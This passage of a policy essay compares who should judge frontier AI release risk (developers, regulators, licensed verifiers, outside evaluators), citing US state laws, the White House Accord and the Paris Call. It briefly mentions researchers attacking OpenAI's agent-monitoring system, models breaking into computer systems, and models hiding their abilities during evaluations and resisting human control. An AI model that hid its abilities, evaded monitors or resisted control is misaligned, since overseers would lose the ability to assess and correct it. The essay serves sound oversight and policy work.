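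New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, and large developers must register with the state by then. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have overruled a developer's judgment. Lawmakers dropped the ban in amendments they agreed on with the governor.

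*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the thinking behind such laws. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more about their safety practices and outside evaluators get legal protection when they test models. It does not endorse any particular law.

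A developer knows its own model best and can act on a bad result within hours. Leaving the judgment with the developer also keeps responsibility in one place, since the company can't later claim that an official approved the decision. But the company profits from the release, while other people bear most of the potential harm. As Jackson and colleagues point out, SB 53 also leaves the method of risk assessment largely undefined, so a developer can comply using a weak method. The fines are small too, since $1 million is less than a day's sales even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

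Supporters can reply that lawsuits are a bigger threat than fines, and that published assessments give injured people evidence of what the company knew. States could also pool what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that they exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The argument about lawsuits works for harms that a company can afford to pay for. If an accident would cost more than the company is worth, the threat of a lawsuit can't make it take the whole loss into account.

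### A regulator judges on other people's findings

A regulator could decide on releases without running the tests itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing such a system in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval to start, as researchers already do for some high-risk biology experiments. At the "release gate", government institutes and other independent bodies would test the finished model, and the regulator would decide whether to authorise it. If the results weren't good enough, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Companies that refused to take part would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

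The European AI Office can already order a model off the market, but developers don't need its approval to release one. Other governments have shown some interest in going further. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The US administration, by contrast, has proposed overriding state AI laws and creating no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

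Only a public authority has a mandate to decide how much risk everyone should bear, and it has no product to sell. It also doesn't need laboratories as good as a developer's if evaluators supply the findings. Critics worry more that it will be too slow and too cautious. A regulator will be blamed if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits they lost if it takes six months to approve a harmless one.

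Belfield answers the worry about speed by proposing to regulate very few models. He expected only a few companies to train models above the threshold, each once or twice a year, which a small expert staff could handle. By 2026 developers were releasing and updating frontier models much more often. A regulator might therefore have to approve a range of changes in advance and reserve full reviews for larger jumps in ability. That would save time, but someone would have to decide what counts as a large jump before the model had been fully tested.

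### A licensed private verifier judges

In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's goals, and any that failed to meet them would lose its licence. Supporters of related plans now speak of independent verification organisations.

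California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but if a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

Private verifiers can pay the salaries that AI experts command and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. But companies may choose the most lenient verifier. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are a discouraging precedent. The SEC officially recognised the agencies, and the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid them. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of these securities and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate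 the crisis.

Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would measure whether each private regulator met its goals, a safeguard the ratings system lacked. That could work for frequent harms, such as errors in loan decisions, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened, because lenient and strict verifiers would have the same clean record until one occurred. A government could remove much of the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers to companies at random and paying them from a common fund, as the Gujarat experiment did. But the market would then no longer reward verifiers for developing cheaper or better methods.

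### The evaluator judges its own findings

METR once disclaimed this role, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots, and its priority was to develop methods that others could use. By autumn 2026 it was publishing conclusions about whether catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low.

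The people who ran the tests know which results are fragile. They may remember that a model's score jumped after a small change to its tools, a detail a regulator could easily miss in a 200-page file. They can also judge quickly because they already know the evidence. But an evaluator that designs a test, runs it and judges the result may repeat its own mistakes. If it overlooked a threat when it chose the questions, it will probably overlook it again when it estimates the risk. An evaluator also has no public mandate to decide how much danger is tolerable.

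METR's judgments partly avoid the problem of mandate because they aren't binding, so a company, a minister or another evaluator can reject them. This makes the judgments easier to justify, but it also means a developer can ignore them more easily.

### What the Accord and the Paris Call ask of evaluators

Two agreements in autumn 2026 gave outside evaluators a place without settling who should make the risk judgment. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls:

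- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

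An evaluator can answer the question in the third layer without judging what risk is acceptable. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of its model's attempts to break into other systems, and it catches half, the monitor is operating as intended. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

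Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also doesn't define who may do these assessments or what makes an assessor independent. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but she is right that the Accord leaves these terms undefined. One company could keep the promise with a few days of interviews, and another with months of testing.

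The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. In the text published on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, build a shared public repository, and comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Evaluators would then supply the findings, and public authorities would decide what is good enough.

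The authorities have not yet agreed on common limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call. On 10 November she counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's list has nine of each and includes Britain and Japan.

### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Cotra wrote her September essay a few days before the Accord, when people were already discussing whether outsiders should verify companies' promises to slow down. She considers verification valuable but thinks the discussion has started in the wrong place. A verifier needs a precise claim and an accepted way to test it, and it has neither for the risk that people lose control of AI. For example, a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned in training to do well on that benchmark.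 No company's public claims cover all the important questions about this risk, so an evaluator could confirm every claim a company made and still miss the danger.

She would have evaluators work more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for many kinds of evidence, and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had made the right call on a hard scientific question. Cotra expects three benefits from this:

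- Companies would learn from one another. Rivalry and the law make it hard for them to share details privately, so they mostly learn from what others publish, and current reports are usually too vague to copy.
- Outside scientists could join the debate over safety standards. They stand to lose from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain much less than company staff from moving fast.
- People could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did careful work or was just friendly to the company.

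In a project that METR published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and this didn't require them to judge how much risk is acceptable. A competitor that learns how the attacks worked can try them on its own monitors, whereas a verdict that OpenAI's monitoring was "adequate" wouldn't help it do that.

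Cotra admits that full transparency isn't possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code. She also doesn't want evaluators to avoid verdicts forever. She thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. She also thinks nobody can write good standards without understanding more clearly what companies do now and how well it works.

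### The case for giving a verdict

Cotra's proposal depends on readers who can use the evidence. There are probably enough of them to find mistakes in a report, but few of them make decisions. A legislator who reads that a model solved 29 of 40 hacking challenges can't easily tell whether to worry. If the evaluator doesn't interpret the number for her, someone else will, possibly the company's lobbyist.

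A developer also finds it harder to ignore an evaluation that states a conclusion. When a clinical trial's monitoring committee recommends stopping, the sponsor has to accept or reject the advice. A developer that receives a 100-page report of mixed findings and no conclusion can promise to study it and still release the model as planned.

The most serious problem with withholding a verdict is that every release involves one, because a developer that releases a model has decided that the risk is tolerable. If the science is too immature for an outsider to make that judgment, it is also too immature for the developer. An evaluator that withholds a verdict for that reason leaves the judgment to the company that profits from the release.

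Cotra could accept most of this. She asks evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions, which assumes they reach conclusions. An evaluator could write that it thinks the risk is high, explain why, and let readers check its reasoning. So the two positions conflict less than they seem to on most questions.

The two views do conflict when the evidence is secret. An evaluator may have seen internal documents that completely change its view but that it can't describe. Cotra thinks a verdict is least useful in this case because nobody can check it, while supporters of verdicts think it matters most because nobody else outside the company has seen the documents. Both are right, so the public needs the verdict and a way to test it, such as a second evaluator with the same access. If there is no second evaluator, the first can still say whether the secret evidence made it more or less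 worried than the public evidence would have, much as METR did in its October review of Anthropic.

### How the two roles hold up under pressure

A company can influence a verdict by getting the evaluator to change just a word or two, such as writing "very low" instead of "low". The evaluator can do this without changing any of its data, and no outsider could prove that it did so to please the company. Published results are harder to distort, since another team may repeat the test. But a company can still steer an evaluator that publishes only evidence towards harmless questions, which would make its report useless even if it were accurate and open. Publishing evidence therefore protects against capture only if the evaluator also controls what it investigates.

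Verdicts carry more legal risk than findings because people rely on them. A French court ordered TÜV to pay about €40 million in total damages over the PIP implants, though a higher court later cancelled the award. A bill of that size could bankrupt a nonprofit evaluator. An evaluator that publishes only findings can also be sued for careless testing, but fewer people could show that they had relied on its findings. The prospect of paying damages might make evaluators more careful with their verdicts, but it might also make them hedge so much that the verdicts are useless.

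A verdict can also protect the developer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient could not use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that the FDA had approved in a full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a similar claim over a drug go ahead. The rulings differed largely because the laws were worded differently. A legislature that sets up verdicts on AI models should therefore say whether a favourable one shields the company, or courts may take years to decide.

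Governments can more easily pressure a body whose conclusion has consequences. A minister who wants a national champion's model released can press a regulator to approve it, but has no equally simple demand to make of an institute that only reports results. Governments can still influence how a public institute presents its results, as the US comparisons with Chinese models suggest. A private evaluator doesn't answer to a minister, but it can lose access to a developer's models if a government pressures the developer.

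Verdicts are faster than open evidence. Outside scientists may need weeks to analyse published data, while a developer may plan to release in ten days. Open evidence is therefore more useful for improving the next release than for stopping the current one.

Whether or not the evaluator gives a verdict, the division of work can help people avoid blame when something goes wrong. An evaluator that gave no verdict can say that it only reported findings, and the developer can say that the evaluator raised no objection. If the evaluator gave a favourable verdict, the developer can say that it relied on expert advice. Assigning blame fairly requires a record of who made the decision, when, and what they knew.

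### The same ambiguous findings under each arrangement

In the water-utility case, the model solved 22 of 40 hacking challenges with standard tools and 29 with better ones, and the threshold was 25. Suppose the developer wants to release the model in ten days, but stronger safeguards would take three more weeks and cost it $30 million in lost business. A successful attack would do $2 billion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent it. Experts who read the findings put the chance of an attack without the safeguards anywhere from 0.3% to 3%.

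The expected damage is therefore between $6 million and $60 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance is above 1.5%. That threshold is inside the experts' range, so reasonable people could decide either way. The times in the table are rough guesses for a case like this one.

| Who judges | What happens | How fast | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An executive reads both scores, decides, and publishes a summary | Hours or days | The developer, mostly in court after the harm |
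| Regulator | Officials ask for another run with better tools, then approve or refuse | A month or more | Officials answer to politicians, and the developer may plead that they approved |
| Licensed verifier | The verifier applies its own criteria, then certifies or refuses | Two or three weeks | The verifier may lose its licence, and the developer may use the certificate as a defence |
| Evaluator | It publishes both scores and calls the risk too high, and the developer still decides | A few days | The evaluator loses credibility, and the developer remains liable |

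The developer and the regulator each have reasons to lean one way. Suppose the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage. Its expected loss from releasing the model is then between $0.6 million and $6 million, far less than the $30 million it would lose by waiting, so it releases the model whichever estimate is right. Now suppose the regulator's officials would take the full blame for an attack but hear few complaints about lost business, so they treat the $30 million as if it were $3 million. They would then refuse the release even at the lowest estimate of the expected damage, $6 million.

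The developer and the regulator reach opposite decisions, and neither would change its decision if better tests showed that the true chance was 0.3% or 3%, so the better evidence wouldn't improve either decision.

The licensed verifier may be no better. Suppose it would lose a client worth $2 million if it refused to certify the model, and a licence worth $20 million if it certified the model and an attack followed. Its expected loss from certifying is between $60,000 and $600,000, so it certifies. If the government assigned its clients and they couldn't leave, refusing would cost it nothing, and it would lean towards refusal, as the regulator does.

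The evaluator loses nothing directly from a delay or an attack, but it might soften its view to keep its access, or exaggerate the danger to look independent. Because it doesn't make the decision, its bias and its judgment both matter less. The developer in this example would release the model anyway unless the evaluator's published opinion made release worse for the developer, for instance by making it much easier for victims to win a lawsuit.

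### Thresholds from a public body, findings from an evaluator

A mixed design would divide the judgment so that no single party's incentives determine it. A public body would set the threshold before anyone had seen the results or knew which company it would hurt. The evaluator would report its findings and how confident it was that the model had crossed the threshold. The developer or regulator responsible for the decision would then follow the rule or give written reasons for departing from it.

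In the water-utility case, the public body might set the threshold at 25 challenges solved with the best tools that a skilled attacker could build in a month. It might require stronger safeguards if the evaluator is more than 50% confident that a model meets the threshold, and closer monitoring after release if the evaluator's confidence is between 10% and 50%. The model scored 29 with tools that the evaluator built in only two weeks, so the evaluator might report that it is 90% confident. The developer would then have to wait three weeks for the safeguards, or have a named executive sign its reasons for releasing sooner.

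There could be a good reason. For example, the 40 challenges might involve office computers, while a water utility's control systems run on different equipment. Outside experts could assess that argument. If an attack followed, it would be clear who had made the decision and what they had known.

US air quality law has worked in a similar way for decades. A committee of independent scientists advises the Environmental Protection Agency on limits for pollutants such as soot, and the agency must explain any important departure from the advice. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal court sent the limit back in 2009 because the agency had not justified it adequately, and in 2012 the agency lowered it to 12.

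In a later case, the same court in 2013 upheld the agency's main health standard for ozone, even though the limit was looser than the committee had advised. One reason was that the committee had not made clear how much of its recommendation was a scientific conclusion and how much was a policy judgment. If AI evaluators mix the two, a decision-maker can dismiss an inconvenient finding as somebody else's opinion about acceptable risk.

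The duty to give reasons had force because a court could reject them. British listed companies have a weaker duty. They must follow a corporate governance code or explain why they haven't, and the body that maintains the code has repeatedly complained that many of the explanations are thin. An AI developer would probably write thin explanations too, unless a regulator or court could reject them and the stricter precaution applied in the meantime. The particle dispute took six years to produce a new limit, and the precaution that applies during such a delay would matter even more for AI.

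Companies would lobby the public body that sets the thresholds, as they do standards committees. But they would have to do so before the results came in, and the rule would also apply to their competitors. That is better than arguing over each release in private. The thresholds would also become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan for replacing both the measures and the numbers attached to them.

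The evaluator's stated confidence would be close to a verdict, but others could check it over time. If an evaluator says it is 80% confident that each of ten models can pass a threshold, later work with better tools should show that about eight of them can. An evaluator that is right about only four has raised too many alarms. Nobody could compile such a record for statements that a model's catastrophic risk is "low", because catastrophes are too rare to check them against.

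The design is much harder to apply to the risk that concerns Cotra most, which is that a model will resist human control. A public body can define a threshold for hacking skill, but nobody knows which score would show that a model is likely to resist control. Evaluators who can't get a model to do a dangerous task also tend to infer that the model can't do it. This inference may be wrong if the model is hiding its abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies it as an unstated assumption behind such tests, and argues that evaluators must state their assumptions for regulation to be effective.

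For that risk, a public body could set requirements for the evidence instead of a limit on the score. It might require an evaluator to read the model's raw reasoning, examine how the company trained it, and list every assumption on which the conclusion depends. The evaluator could then report that the evidence supports the developer's safety claim, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it. At present, the evidence often wouldn't settle it. Under this rule, a developer could no longer treat an unsettled claim as permission to release the model, and would have to explain in writing why it was releasing it despite the uncertainty.
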